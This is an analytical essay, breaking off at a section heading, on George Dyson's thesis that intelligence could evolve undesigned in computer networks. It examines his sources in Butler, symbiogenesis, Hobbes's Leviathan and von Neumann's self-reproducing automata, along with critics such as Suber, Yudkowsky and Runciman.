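# George Dyson's 1997 argument that intelligence evolves in computer networks without a designer

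## Dyson's claim and the ideas it rests on

*Darwin Among the Machines: The Evolution of Global Intelligence* is a 1997 book by George Dyson, an American historian of technology. Dyson argues that machine intelligence will grow out of networks of computers, programs and people, rather than arrive from a laboratory as a finished invention. He expects this to happen as simpler parts join into larger ones, much as complex living things evolved from simpler ones. Such a system is undesigned in the sense that nobody planned its overall behaviour, even if people made every part. Most of the book is history, from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century to the World Wide Web, and Dyson states his thesis mainly in short reflections at the ends of chapters.

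Dyson, born in 1953, grew up on the grounds of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, worked and where the mathematician John von Neumann had built one of the first electronic computers. At sixteen he left to live in a tree house in the Pacific Northwest and work on boats, according to Mateosian's (1997) review in IEEE Micro, *Darwin among the Machines*. Edge's short biography, *George Dyson*, describes him as "a historian among futurists", which is about right. Paul Baran, an engineer whose work on communication networks appears in Dyson's book, highly praised its accuracy, according to Ware's (1997) message to a mailing list that spring, *Darwin Among the Machines*.

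The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined humanity's heirs as robots, each with its own mind and body, whereas Dyson's successor has no single body and includes people among its parts. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, points out that Dyson considers a partnership in which people and machines already depend on each other and change together, and ignores stand-alone robots that walk about and pass for human in conversation. Dyson told the journalist Andrew Leonard, in Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997), that without all the people at their desks, the Net "wouldn't function for a minute".

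Dyson took his title from a letter by Samuel Butler, the future novelist, who was farming sheep in New Zealand and had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The Christchurch newspaper The Press printed the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler traced all machinery back to the lever, much as a naturalist might trace animals to a common ancestor, and proposed that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shaped plants and animals. He argued that machines were improving far faster than living things. People were also giving them increasing power to regulate themselves, which would one day be to them what intellect is to us, and so "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler thought these successors would keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them kindly because each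 side needed the other and machines could not breed without human help. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

Butler's mechanism is selection, in which variants that copy or persist better become more common. His example was the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He wrote that if everyone came to use watches, clocks would go extinct like the early saurians. Watches do not have to reproduce themselves for this to happen, as long as people keep making the kinds that do well. Dyson relies on the same idea when he applies selection to software.

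### Life by joining

Darwin pictured evolution as a tree whose branches divide. Dyson also relies on symbiogenesis, in which branches join as simpler organisms that once lived apart form a lasting union and become a new, more complex organism. A familiar example is the lichen, a partnership of a fungus and an alga. Lichens sustain life in the otherwise barren Russian north, so Dyson (1997) finds it natural that Russian botanists led the way in studying such unions. He makes this point in the extract from *Darwin Among the Machines* that the website Edge published that July.

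One of them, Konstantin Merezhkovsky, named the theory in a 1909 book. He had made the main argument in 1905, according to *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin*, a history by Martin, Garg and Zimorski (2015). He thought chloroplasts, the green bodies that turn light into food in plant cells, were the reduced descendants of free-living bacteria that had come to live inside a larger cell. Boris Kozo-Polyansky expanded the theory in 1924 and tied it to Darwin's. Few biologists elsewhere took it seriously, and the American cell biologist Edmund Wilson dismissed it in 1925 as "an entertaining fantasy".

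Merezhkovsky was right about chloroplasts but overlooked mitochondria, which supply a complex cell with most of its energy. The American biologist Lynn Margulis brought both into one account. Her 1967 paper, published under the name Lynn Sagan after fifteen journals had reportedly rejected it, argued that mitochondria and chloroplasts came from separate bacteria that had entered larger cells. The bacteria gradually lost their independence but kept a little of their own DNA. According to *Symbiosis is woman* (2026), an article on women in the field, the discovery of DNA inside the chloroplasts of an alga was important support for her account. Biologists now accept both unions. Kutschera (2011), in *From the scala naturae to the symbiogenetic and dynamic tree of life*, dates the origin of mitochondria to between 2,200 and 1,500 million years ago and that of chloroplasts to between 1,500 and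 1,200 million years ago. Martin and colleagues credit mitochondria with raising the energy available per gene by orders of magnitude, and they regard this as the reason complex cells exist.

Dyson also drew on an idea of Merezhkovsky's that has held up less well. Merezhkovsky believed that life began as two substances, one of which supplied the cell's nucleus and the other the material around it, and Dyson compared them to software and hardware. But the idea that the nucleus began as a swallowed microbe has met many difficulties. For example, the nucleus makes no energy of its own, and its membrane is unlike that of any free-living cell. The comparison to software and hardware may still be useful as a picture, but it has no support from biology.

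Merezhkovsky also offered symbiogenesis as a replacement for natural selection, and some later enthusiasts have treated the two as rivals. Kutschera thinks this is a mistake, because unions produce new kinds of cell and selection then determines which of them last. Dyson's argument requires both processes, since joining combines equipment and programs into larger systems and selection improves them.

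Dyson uses probability to explain why joining matters so much, with a book as his example. Nobody would arrive at a book by shuffling letters. Letters make words, words make sentences, sentences make paragraphs, and at each level the search runs over units that already work. In a sentence of five six-letter words, for instance, there are about 3 × 10⁴² ways to fill the thirty places with letters of the alphabet, and only 10²⁰ ways to fill the five word positions from a dictionary of 10,000 words. Most of those word sequences are nonsense too, but the second search is smaller by a factor of more than 10²².

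The saving depends on the dictionary already existing, and on its words staying intact while someone or something tries them in combination. Biology met this condition because the bacteria that became mitochondria were already living on their own. Whatever parts combine inside a computer network would likewise have to be worth copying by themselves before the larger whole exists.

### The argument in four steps

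In philosophy, a whole shows emergence when it behaves in ways that nobody can predict by studying its parts separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* divides the idea into dependence and autonomy. A tornado has both, because it depends on the air and dust that make it up, yet a meteorologist can understand it very well without knowing any particle physics. Philosophers call emergence weak if the basic physics still determines everything that happens, and strong if the whole introduces fundamentally new causal powers. Dyson's argument does not require strong emergence.

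Collective intelligence is problem-solving ability that a group has but none of its parts has alone. The brain is an example, since no single neuron can read a sentence or plan a journey.

With these terms in hand, the argument that Dyson spreads over a whole book comes to four steps, each with its own supporting cases.

1. All intelligence is collective. Dyson says this equally of a billion neurons, a billion microprocessors and the molecules of a single cell. Besides the brain, his main case is Hobbes's state, an artificial person whose parts are citizens.
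2. Complex wholes arise most probably by the joining of simpler wholes. Here he relies on the history of the cell, on von Neumann's theory of games, in which players form coalitions because they gain more together than apart, and on the number organisms that the mathematician Nils Barricelli bred in a computer from 1953.
3. Code and computers now copy, combine and undergo selection. Von Neumann's theory of self-copying machines supports the first part of this. For the rest Dyson turns to the spread of software, first on disks and then over packet networks, which send messages in small pieces by whatever route is open.
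4. A higher-level intelligence can therefore form that no one planned and that its own parts may not recognise. Dyson's candidate is the World Wide Web together with the people who use it.

John Brockman, who runs Edge, introduced the extract there by saying that Dyson sees the Web as a "sentient being", but the phrase is Brockman's. The four steps are about solving problems, and a reader can accept all of them without believing that a network feels anything.

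Step 4, the last step, does not follow from steps 1 and 2. Those steps start from a finished whole. In step 1, an intelligence turns out to have parts, and in step 2, a complex organism probably came from a union. Step 4 starts instead from parts that have joined and concludes that an intelligence may follow. But joined parts need not produce intelligence, since a fingernail is a collection of cells just as a brain is.

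Biology suggests that the gap is wide, since unions between organisms are common but those that open a new level of life are extremely rare. Cells that can engulf their prey have taken in bacteria as lasting residents countless times, and Martin and colleagues observe that none of these partnerships has produced anything like a second origin of mitochondria. They know of one union that resembles a second origin of complex cells, between a bacterium and a microbe of another ancient group, the archaea, which gave rise to the salt-loving haloarchaea. Step 4 therefore remains possible, and its wording, "can", requires no more than that. It gives no reason to expect such an intelligence soon. Any further support has to come from step 3, through evidence about what code and computers do when they combine.

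Dyson's clause about parts that fail to recognise the whole also needs scrutiny. He took it from Butler, who complained that people grant intelligence only to what thinks as they do, and from Barricelli, who remarked that nobody calls a person unintelligent because a single neuron does nothing clever. Dyson argues likewise that the lack of intelligence in each computer is no evidence about computers together. This is fair, but it also means that failing to notice a global intelligence is very weak evidence against his thesis, so the thesis needs some other test.

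### Is software alive enough to evolve?

In the extract, Dyson himself raises the most natural objection, asking whether the comparison with evolution is deeply flawed. People design, debug and copy software, whereas organisms reproduce on their own and vary at random in an environment that has no goal.

Dyson's reply relies on his father's distinction between replication, which makes an exact copy, and reproduction, which makes a similar one. Genes replicate, while an organism reproduces when DNA copied inside it helps build another organism of roughly the same kind. Dyson compares software to DNA. A program needs a computer and an owner before it can spread, but this makes the comparison closer, because DNA does nothing on its own either.

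Freeman Dyson had gone further and suggested that life began twice, first as creatures that had a metabolism but reproduced only roughly, and separately as molecules that replicated exactly but had no metabolism. In his view, the molecules probably began as parasites on the creatures. Selection was already at work before the two met, because it needs only rough copying. George Dyson applies this scheme to machines. He suggests that anyone looking for artificial life should expect to find metabolism and replication each without the other before finding them together. He thinks the world of the 1990s fit this description, with code replicating through a mass of powered hardware. He acknowledges that the hypothesis may be wrong about the first living things.

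The comparison with DNA answers half of the complaint well, since viruses depend on a host and still evolve. It helps much less with the other half, which was about design, because programmers have a purpose and mutations do not. Dyson has two answers to this, though he does not present them as such. The first is that machines evolve partly in the way described by Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who held that creatures pass on improvements acquired during life. A programmer who fixes a fault passes the improvement on to every later copy, so this kind of evolution would run faster than Darwin's. The second is that the engineers who wrote each program had a purpose for that program, but it does not follow that any of them had a purpose for the whole network. The second answer seems better because it keeps what was distinctive in the thesis. However, it needs evidence about how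 the whole network behaves, and Dyson offers less evidence about that than about anything else.

Dyson compares designing a mind and growing one to two ways of building a boat. A kayak builder assembles a frame and stretches a skin over it, which he likens to making a computer and its code. A dugout canoe maker starts with a whole tree and removes wood until a boat is left. He says brains form the second way, since a baby has more neurons than an adult and growing up partly means losing those that serve no purpose. He thinks the Web may be developing the same way, through a great surplus of mostly useless connections, most of which will disappear.

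### On the side of the machines

Dyson, who builds kayaks and worries about losing ten thousand years of Inuit design, does not write as an enthusiast for what he describes. The book's best-known passage imagines evolution as a three-player game between human beings, nature and machines. Dyson says he is "firmly on the side of nature" but suspects that nature "is on the side of the machines". Mateosian was unsure that the book had an identifiable thesis, and took this passage as the nearest thing to one.

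When single cells joined into bodies, the body gained abilities that no cell had, and the cells lost the ability to live independently. Dyson told Salon that for the cells, the arrival of multicellular life "was the end of freedom", and that people are at that stage now. He said that whether this is good or bad depends on how one looks at it, but he thought it reasonable to feel threatened, since every form of life is loyal to its own kind. Leonard drew a further worry from the comparison with the growing brain. If a network keeps the parts that serve it and sheds the rest, it might shed human cleverness, and people could become individually duller as the network they belong to becomes more capable.

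The comparison has a weak point, however. The cells of a body mostly carry the same genes, so a liver cell that leaves no descendants still helps pass on its genes when the body thrives. The users of a network have no such shared stake in it. They can leave, quarrel or pursue conflicting goals, and we can't tell from the biology of the body whether such a union will last.

### What the first critics made of it

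Suber admired the book but found it somewhat frustrating. He thought its history of the period before the twentieth century was richer than any other he knew, and that Dyson had told it for the sake of the thesis. Yet Dyson gives the thesis only those brief reflections, which are "sometimes oracular" and loosely tied to the evidence of the preceding chapter. Suber's verdict was "important if true", a phrase a colleague writes in the margins of student papers. He allowed that the idea might not yet be ready for the detailed argument philosophers expect. That is a fair excuse for a book published in 1997, but it gets weaker as new cases appear each year.

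Leonard had a similar difficulty. He wrote that, however persuasive the arguments, it is never clear how routers, fast lines and torrents of data add up to an intelligent species. Dyson answered in the interview that one can only hint at such things and has to rely heavily on analogy. His answer reflects a view that he repeats in the book and credits to von Neumann, that a sufficiently complex system is its own simplest description. If so, nobody can write a short account of how the network thinks. The drawback is that there is then no such account from which to derive predictions, and Mateosian noticed that Dyson makes none.

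Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made a more general attack on this way of talking in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), though he was not discussing Dyson. He objects to people who call intelligence an emergent phenomenon and think they have explained it. He argues that everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller things, so the label fits a market crash and a calm market equally well and doesn't help anyone predict either. He accepts the verb in a statement such as "chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms", because a specific theory follows, with parts that one can examine and test.

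Dyson concedes much of this in advance. In the book he defines emergent behaviour as "what's left after everything else has been explained", and he regards explanations of emergence as a kind of conjuring trick. On that definition, "emergent" is only a label for what is still unexplained, so emergence cannot cause anything, and a behaviour stops being emergent once someone explains it.

The one honest use of the word "emergent" is to rule something out. Calling the order in a market emergent denies that anyone dictated it, and Dyson mostly uses the idea this way, to argue against the picture of a mind built to a plan. The danger is in moving from this modest claim to a bold one. A commenter on *the reality of emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrated the difference using all the possible ways of wiring up a hundred billion neurons. The modest claim is that at least one of these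 arrangements is conscious although no single neuron is. The bold claim is that most of them are, so anyone who connects enough parts will eventually get a mind. Another commenter doubted that anybody really believes the bold version. Dyson's wording generally stays with the modest claim, though the book's mood suggests that the Web will become conscious.

Steps 2 and 3 of Dyson's argument pass Yudkowsky's test because they don't depend on the word "emergence". They rely on joining, copying and selection, which are mechanisms an experimenter can set up and observe. Step 4 needs a model, but Dyson offers an analogy instead.

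Margulis did not share these objections in her review of the book, *Perfection in grenade throwing* (Times Higher Education, 1998). She called the book scholarly and deep, and found it so compelling because Dyson makes no attempt to separate fables from facts, the looseness that bothered Suber. Butler had come to believe that living things help to direct their own evolution, by "cunning" as well as luck, and that their tools and machines evolve along with them. Margulis sided with Butler and Dyson against Darwin on this, and highlighted the tendency of whatever multiplies to form alliances.

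Her support carries weight on the biology of unions, a subject she had done more than anyone to revive. But she was hardly a neutral judge, since Dyson had built on her work and she had argued for Butler's view in a book of her own. In her review, she endorsed the claim that life and machines evolve together. That claim, which could also be made of a beaver and its dam, is much easier to accept than a global intelligence.

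## Hobbes: the state as an artificial person

Dyson begins his history with Thomas Hobbes, who thought that human reasoning was a kind of calculation and that a state was an artificial man made of people. Hobbes presented both ideas in *Leviathan* (1651), which he published near the end of a long exile in Paris. England had just been through a civil war, and he wanted to show why people should accept a single power strong enough to prevent another.

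### The artificial man

Hobbes starts his Introduction by claiming that life "is but a motion of limbs" that some part inside the body sets going. A watch also moves this way, by springs and wheels, so he asks why we may not say that all automata, or engines that move themselves, "have an artificial life". He then compares the body to a machine, in which the heart is a spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels. If life is only motion, a living body and a watch are the same kind of thing and differ mainly in who made them.

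Hobbes thinks human art can also imitate man, God's finest work. The result is the commonwealth or state, "an artificial man" larger and stronger than the natural man it exists to protect. Sovereignty, the supreme power to command, is its soul, because it gives life and motion to the whole body. Magistrates and other officers are its joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that make each joint do its duty. Its members' wealth is its strength, counsellors are its memory, and equity and laws are its "artificial reason and will". Sedition is its sickness and civil war its death. Hobbes compares the agreements that first joined its parts to God's words at the creation, "let us make man".

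The book's frontispiece shows this creature as a giant whose body is made up of small people. Hobbes says that man is both its material and its maker. The comparison with a watch fails here because the people who make a state, unlike a watchmaker, are also its parts and have opinions about how it should run.

### Reasoning as adding and subtracting

In chapter 5, Hobbes defines reason as reckoning, by which he means adding and subtracting. He applies these operations well beyond arithmetic, and says that where there is no room for them, reason has "nothing at all to do". A logician adds two names to make a statement, and two statements to make a syllogism, an argument in which a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, "a watch is an engine" joins two names. Adding "every engine needs a source of motion" gives the conclusion that a watch needs a source of motion. Someone who has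 the conclusion and one premise can subtract to find the other. Similarly, writers on politics add up agreements to find people's duties, and lawyers add laws and facts to find who is in the right.

The items added in Hobbes's reckoning are words, so the result is only as reliable as their definitions. He compares someone who takes conclusions on trust to a head of a household who adds up the totals of the bills without checking how each was calculated. He also lists metaphor among seven causes of absurdity and excludes it from reckoning. By that rule, his comparison of the state to an artificial man can illustrate an argument about the state but can't prove one. The same limit applies to everyone who has used the comparison since.

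People may reckon carefully and still disagree. Hobbes does not think an account is correct merely because many people have approved it. To avoid coming to blows, the parties must choose an arbitrator and accept the verdict, which ends the quarrel even if it is wrong.

### What Dyson takes from him

Dyson combines two ideas from Hobbes's *Leviathan*. If reasoning is adding and subtracting, a machine that adds and subtracts does some of what a mind does. And if the state can be an artificial man made up of natural ones, people can also be parts of a larger intelligence. According to a 1997 review of Dyson's book, posted to the Interesting People mailing list, a person's life and thought are of a higher order than those of the heart or the muscles, and the group intelligence that people, institutions and machines form together is of a higher order still.

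In *Retrospect* (2009), a column for the magazine Make, Dyson wrote that Hobbes believed the commonwealth would coalesce into Leviathan through the power of its institutions and the ingenuity of its machines. He also said that Hobbes predicted the era of digital computation. This gives Hobbes too much credit, because his Introduction mentions machines to explain what kind of thing a state is, and he lists officials, laws, wealth and agreements as the state's parts, but no machines. His definitions allow for a body made of people and machines together, but Dyson added that idea himself, drawing on Butler.

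In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, quotes Dyson's description of Leviathan as "a diffuse, distributed, artificial organism", which Dyson considers closer to the computing of the twenty-first century than to the self-contained machines of the twentieth. Whether the description fits depends on what holds the artificial man together.

### Actors and authors

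Hobbes answers that question in chapter 16. He defines a person as anyone whose words and actions count either as their own or as representing someone else's. The first kind is a natural person and the second an artificial one. The word "person" comes from the Latin for an actor's mask, and Hobbes calls the representative the actor. Whoever owns the actor's words and actions, as one might own goods, is the author. An agreement that the actor makes with the author's authority binds the author as if the author had made it.

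In Hobbes's theory, a state begins when every member of a crowd agrees with every other to let one man or one assembly act for them all. The subjects make this agreement only with each other, so the sovereign cannot break it.

Suppose 1,000 farmers form a commonwealth, and 600 of them vote for Maud as sovereign while 400 vote for someone else. Maud signs a treaty promising a neighbouring state 1,000 barrels of grain a year, one from each farmer, in return for peace. Maud is the actor, and every farmer, including the 400 who voted against her, is an author of the treaty, because each authorised her to act for the common peace. A farmer who thinks the treaty foolish and keeps his barrel is breaking his own promise. If Maud punishes him, he can't complain of injustice, since he authorised the punishment too.

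Suppose Maud sends an envoy with authority to promise 500 barrels, and the envoy promises 1,000. The promise binds nobody at home beyond the 500. Hobbes says that anyone who deals with a representative without knowing the limits of the representative's authority does so at their own peril.

The farmers can still disagree about everything else. They are one person because Maud is one, which Hobbes calls "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented". If an assembly rules instead, it must reach a single voice by voting, and Hobbes describes the count as a kind of subtraction. When seven members vote yes and four vote no, the four noes cancel four yeses, and the remaining three count as everyone's voice. When six vote each way, no votes remain, and the assembly may be "mute and incapable of action".

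An overseer may represent even an object, such as a bridge or a hospital, but the object cannot authorise anyone, so the overseer's authority has to come from whoever owns or governs it.

### A state with a head, a network without one

People create Hobbes's state deliberately, by covenant, and a sovereign speaks for it. Nobody planned Dyson's network as a whole, and nobody could sign a treaty on its behalf. Its users are therefore a multitude of separate persons under the definitions in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*. Hobbes also allows an overseer to represent a bridge with authority from its owner, but the network has no single owner who could appoint one. The lack of a single owner is also a problem for modern liability law.

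Hobbes considered a society with no covenant and no head. He says bees and ants live together with no direction except their own judgements and appetites. Such a society is closer to Dyson's picture than Leviathan is, but Hobbes gives six reasons why people cannot live this way. They compete for honour. They enjoy what sets them above others, whereas a bee that pursues its own good serves the hive. Many think they could govern better than the people in charge, some use words to make evil look like good, and people are most troublesome when most at ease. Finally, bees agree by nature, but people need a covenant and a power to enforce it. Most of these reasons apply to the users of Dyson's network but not to its computers.

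The political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat finds further evidence against an undesigned reading in Hobbes's use of the word "automata". Bhorat (2019), in *Automata in the Political Thought of Thomas Hobbes*, notes that *Leviathan* mentions automata only once, and traces the Greek word through Hobbes's other writings. Ancient authors could use it for anything that happened by chance or of its own accord. Hobbes kept that sense in his 1629 translation of Thucydides, where it describes fires that start by themselves. By 1656 he was arguing that people call an event spontaneous when they do not see its cause, and that chance produces nothing. In his late translation of the *Iliad*, the gates of Olympus still open by themselves, but he adds that Jove gave them the power. Bhorat concludes that Hobbes removed chance from the commonwealth and cast the political thinker as its architect.

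Hobbes would probably have disliked Dyson's account, but this weakens it less than it may seem, because an event can have causes without a planner. Every market price, for example, has causes, though usually nobody planned it.

In Dyson's defence, real states also grew without a plan, and *Leviathan* partly allows for this. Besides the commonwealth founded by agreement, Hobbes describes a commonwealth by acquisition, which arises when a father rules his children or a conqueror spares the defeated in return for obedience. He calls cities and kingdoms "but greater families" that enlarge their territory for their own security. Nobody in such a history has to intend the resulting state. Two hostile reviewers of Runciman's book unintentionally support this defence. Eagleton (2023) argues in *David Runciman's armchair politics* that understanding actual states means studying the colonialism, conflict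 and revolution that formed them. Steve Donoghue writes in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman* that power shapes states and profit shapes corporations, and that no state or corporation ever came into being as a tool.

The covenant may also be a justification of the state rather than a history of it. Hobbes writes that people unite "as if every man should say to every man" that he gives up his right of governing himself, and the "as if" suggests that nobody ever had to say it. In the philosopher John Gray's similar reading in *The New Leviathans*, the lawless condition that the covenant ends is a breakdown that could happen at any time rather than a stage in the distant past. The covenant would then explain why people already living under a state should obey it, without explaining how the state began.

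This answers the objection about design but not the one about the head, since a state that began in conquest still has a sovereign, and for Hobbes the sovereign makes the state a single whole. And if the covenant is only a justification, it no longer shows how separate parts come to act as a whole, which is what Dyson needed from it. He can still use Hobbes for the first step of his argument, because a state is a clear case of a being made of people that acts as one. But he has better examples of a whole without a head. Suber notes that Dyson also discusses free-market economies, which have no sovereign.

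### Does the state think?

Runciman agrees that Hobbes's state resembles a machine, but he rejects Dyson's view of what the machine does. He argues that Hobbes's state moves like a watch, but that Hobbes never says it has an intelligence of its own, just as he doesn't believe a watch can think. Many people acting together are stronger than one, but not cleverer, and Hobbes thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members. He preferred monarchy because it spared a country the worst of this collective idiocy, but the monarch might be an idiot too, so the state had to work with anyone in charge.

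Runciman overstates the point a little. A state with a memory and an "artificial reason and will" has some of the parts of a mind. If lawyers reason by adding laws to facts, a judge who does the same in court is reasoning on the state's behalf. But the reasoning takes place in the judge's head, and the state enforces the verdict. Hobbes's state has collective intelligence only in a limited sense, because it solves one problem that its subjects could not solve alone, keeping the peace, and does so mainly through fear.

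### Runciman on states, corporations and AI

Runciman's own term for the state is an artificial agent, something people have made that can act in its own right. He treats thinking and acting as separable. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing anything, and a group of mathematicians can work through a problem together without building anything. Corporations are artificial agents too. He dates modern states to the seventeenth century and modern corporations to the eighteenth and nineteenth. Both have powers that no individual has, such as outliving everyone who works for them and carrying out decisions on an enormous scale. People can also copy the model from one place to another, which he thinks was very hard with the states of the ancient world. His evidence is that Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous although they have little else in common.

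He partly credits these agents with the growth in wealth and lifespans over the past two centuries. He calls that change the First Singularity, borrowing the futurists' term for a moment when machines transform what it is to be human. On this view, AI would be the second, and the record of the first, including its wars and colonial exploitation, is evidence about what to expect.

Runciman also concludes that AI cannot be considered alone, because states and corporations built it and are competing to control it. He fears that states and corporations might instead cooperate with AI and leave people out. According to Eagleton, the book presents a choice between giving AI more political power, which would produce better answers but worse accountability, and widening public participation, which would do the reverse.

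In a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*, 2023), Runciman named four main risks of catastrophe: killer robots, climate change, nuclear war, and biological attack or accident. He said that states and corporations control all four, and that if killer robots come, it will be because people lost control of "the political and economic machines that organize our world". He therefore wants better institutions, including dull things such as well-structured company boards.

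Runciman used an example from a few days earlier, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He compared this to being fired by ChatGPT, and observed that Altman's cleverness did not help him once a majority of the six-member board had turned against him. Later events fit Runciman's argument less well, because most of the staff threatened to leave and Altman was back within days.

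Hobbes worried about artificial bodies inside the state. Bryan Appleyard, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), recalls Hobbes's description of corporations as lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater one, like "worms in the entrails of a natural man". A lesser commonwealth is dangerous because it can compete with the state for obedience. The East India Company, a trading company, came to have its own army. Runciman told Lewis that even the most powerful companies today have no army or currency of their own, and that the US Treasury quickly stopped Facebook's planned currency, Libra. Hobbes sees an organism living inside another as a disease, whereas Dyson thinks it may be the start of symbiogenesis.

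The reviewers disagree about how far the comparison with AI holds. Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, welcomes it and argues that people must repair states and corporations to have any chance of living decently with AI. But Smith calls states and corporations "artificial intelligences", a label Runciman refuses to give Hobbes's state.

Eagleton complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and seems to apply it to anything collective. If so, even a village choir would be artificial, and the comparison with AI is rather weak. Eagleton also denies that the state was ever an independent machine, arguing that it served a particular class. He asks whether the "we" who supposedly handed over control includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism. If he is right, some people have controlled the state all along, and the question for AI is who controls it.

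Donoghue's main objection, in Open Letters Review, is that states and corporations consist of people and cannot exist without them, while AI increasingly operates apart from the people who made it. This is the most damaging objection to the inference about AI. Officials and employees can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, as OpenAI's staff showed when they threatened to walk out. A system with no human parts has nobody inside it to refuse, so centuries of living with states may be a poor guide to it. Runciman partly anticipates this objection, writing that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up and that thinking machines may change that. The objection has less force against Dyson, whose network still has people in it.

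## Von Neumann: self-copying machines and coalitions

Hobbes's state needs a sovereign, so Dyson turned to John von Neumann for an account of how separate parts come to act as a whole with nobody in charge. In the 1940s von Neumann developed two separate theories, which Dyson combined. One describes a machine that builds a copy of itself, and the other describes games and the coalitions that players form in them.

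### A machine that builds its own kind

Von Neumann began with the puzzle of how living things can have offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long periods, descendants far more elaborate than their ancestors. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it needs a full plan of the product as well as the means to carry it out. Judging by factories, each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than the one before.

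He gave his answer in lectures in 1948 and 1949, and died in 1957 without finishing the book he had promised. The published version, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), is partly a reconstruction. Its editor, Arthur Burks, worked from a poor transcript of a lost recording and from audience members' notes, so the wording of the 1949 lectures is not always von Neumann's own.

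The machine, or automaton, floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. In a talk to friends in June 1948, von Neumann described eight kinds of parts. Four handle signals, for instance by passing a signal on only when two arrive together. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when it receives a signal, a tool that welds and a tool that cuts. To join two girders, the machine contracts its muscles to pull the ends together and then welds them. Von Neumann ignored the need for fuel. He also warned that a bad choice of parts would ruin the exercise, because parts as capable as whole organisms would already have the abilities he wanted to explain, while the physics of parts as small as atoms would obscure the question.

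The machine's plan is a chain of girders as well. A side piece attached at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0, so a long enough chain can list the steps for building any machine X. Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the chain that describes X. He then defined three units:

- The constructor A follows φ(X), using it up as it goes, and builds X from the loose parts.
- The copier B takes φ(X) and turns out two identical chains.
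- The controller C runs B, then runs A on one of the two chains, and finally ties the new X to the other chain and cuts them loose.

Together these units turn φ(X) into X with its own plan attached. Since X can be any machine, it can be A + B + C, and the process then runs as follows:

1. The parent starts as (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
2. B copies the plan, which gives (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
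3. A uses up one plan to build a second machine, which gives (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
4. C ties the second machine to the remaining plan and releases (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), which is what the parent was at the start.

In this version the parent gives away its only plan. Burks points out that if B makes three copies of the plan instead of two, the parent keeps one, and the process ends with two complete machines.

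The parent uses the plan in two ways, as instructions to follow and as a text to copy. If it only followed the instructions, it would build an A + B + C that had no plan and so could not reproduce. The plan also could not include a description of itself, because that description would need its own description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's plan describes only the machine, and B copies the chain joint by joint without interpreting it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* identifies this double use as the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for the daughter cell. In the terms Dyson took from his father, the plan replicates and the machine reproduces.

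Von Neumann also wanted the machine to pass on changes. He observed that a growing crystal copies itself in a naive sense, but that nobody is willing to call this self-reproduction. So he added a fourth unit D, which can be any device, such as a lamp. A machine that carries the plan φ(A + B + C + D) produces offspring with lamps. If an accident changes a joint in the part of the plan that describes the lamp, the offspring and their descendants have a different lamp, because B copies the altered plan. The same accident in the part that describes A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

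Damage to the parent's own lamp, however, does not affect the offspring, because nothing copies the damage back into the plan. An improvement to the lamp would not be passed on either. Von Neumann's automaton therefore can't evolve in the Lamarckian way that Dyson suggests for machines. Software can, but only because a programmer edits the plan directly, so the Lamarckian part of machine evolution comes from people who have a purpose.

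### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how much a machine can do, rather than how intricate it looks. He said that nobody knew how to measure it, and used the number of parts as a crude stand-in. He claimed that a machine with fewer than a certain number of parts can make only machines simpler than itself, while one above that threshold can make others as complex as itself or more so, and the growth in complexity can become "explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but he had no good estimate.

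His construction supports only some of this. It shows that a machine can build another as complex as itself, and also a larger one, since an A + B + C that carries the plan for A + B + C + D will build that machine. But someone had to write D into the plan. For descendants to become more complex without help, accidents would have to lengthen the plan and selection would have to keep the better versions, and von Neumann demonstrated neither.

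Von Neumann knew this was missing. In November 1952 he discussed it with his friend Stanislaw Ulam, another mathematician, on a bench in Central Park. *Theory of Games and Economic Misbehavior* (Dyson, 2009) quotes Ulam's notes. Ulam thought that real evolution among automata would require "an enormous amount of probabilistic superstructure", and that they should probably leave it out unless it proved to be the crux of the problem. It probably was the crux, since Dyson's argument is about evolution.

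Later work has also narrowed what the threshold can mean. Pesavento (1995) notes in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that the computer scientist Christopher Langton showed a pattern can reproduce itself without being able to construct everything else as well. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* treats the threshold as the minimum for evolution by inherited variation rather than for copying alone, which fits von Neumann's remark about crystals. Reaching the threshold may still not be enough to keep producing novelty, since many evolving systems in computers produce a burst of it and then settle down, according to Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) in *Digital Genesis*.

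Dyson can use the threshold to answer anyone who says that machines can only make lesser machines. But it also makes it harder to believe that the process began without a designer. If the smallest machine that can evolve has millions of parts, one will almost never form by chance. Von Neumann called the existence of living things "a miracle of the first magnitude", and self-reproduction makes their existence less miraculous only once there is a first organism.

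### The simplest description of a complex system

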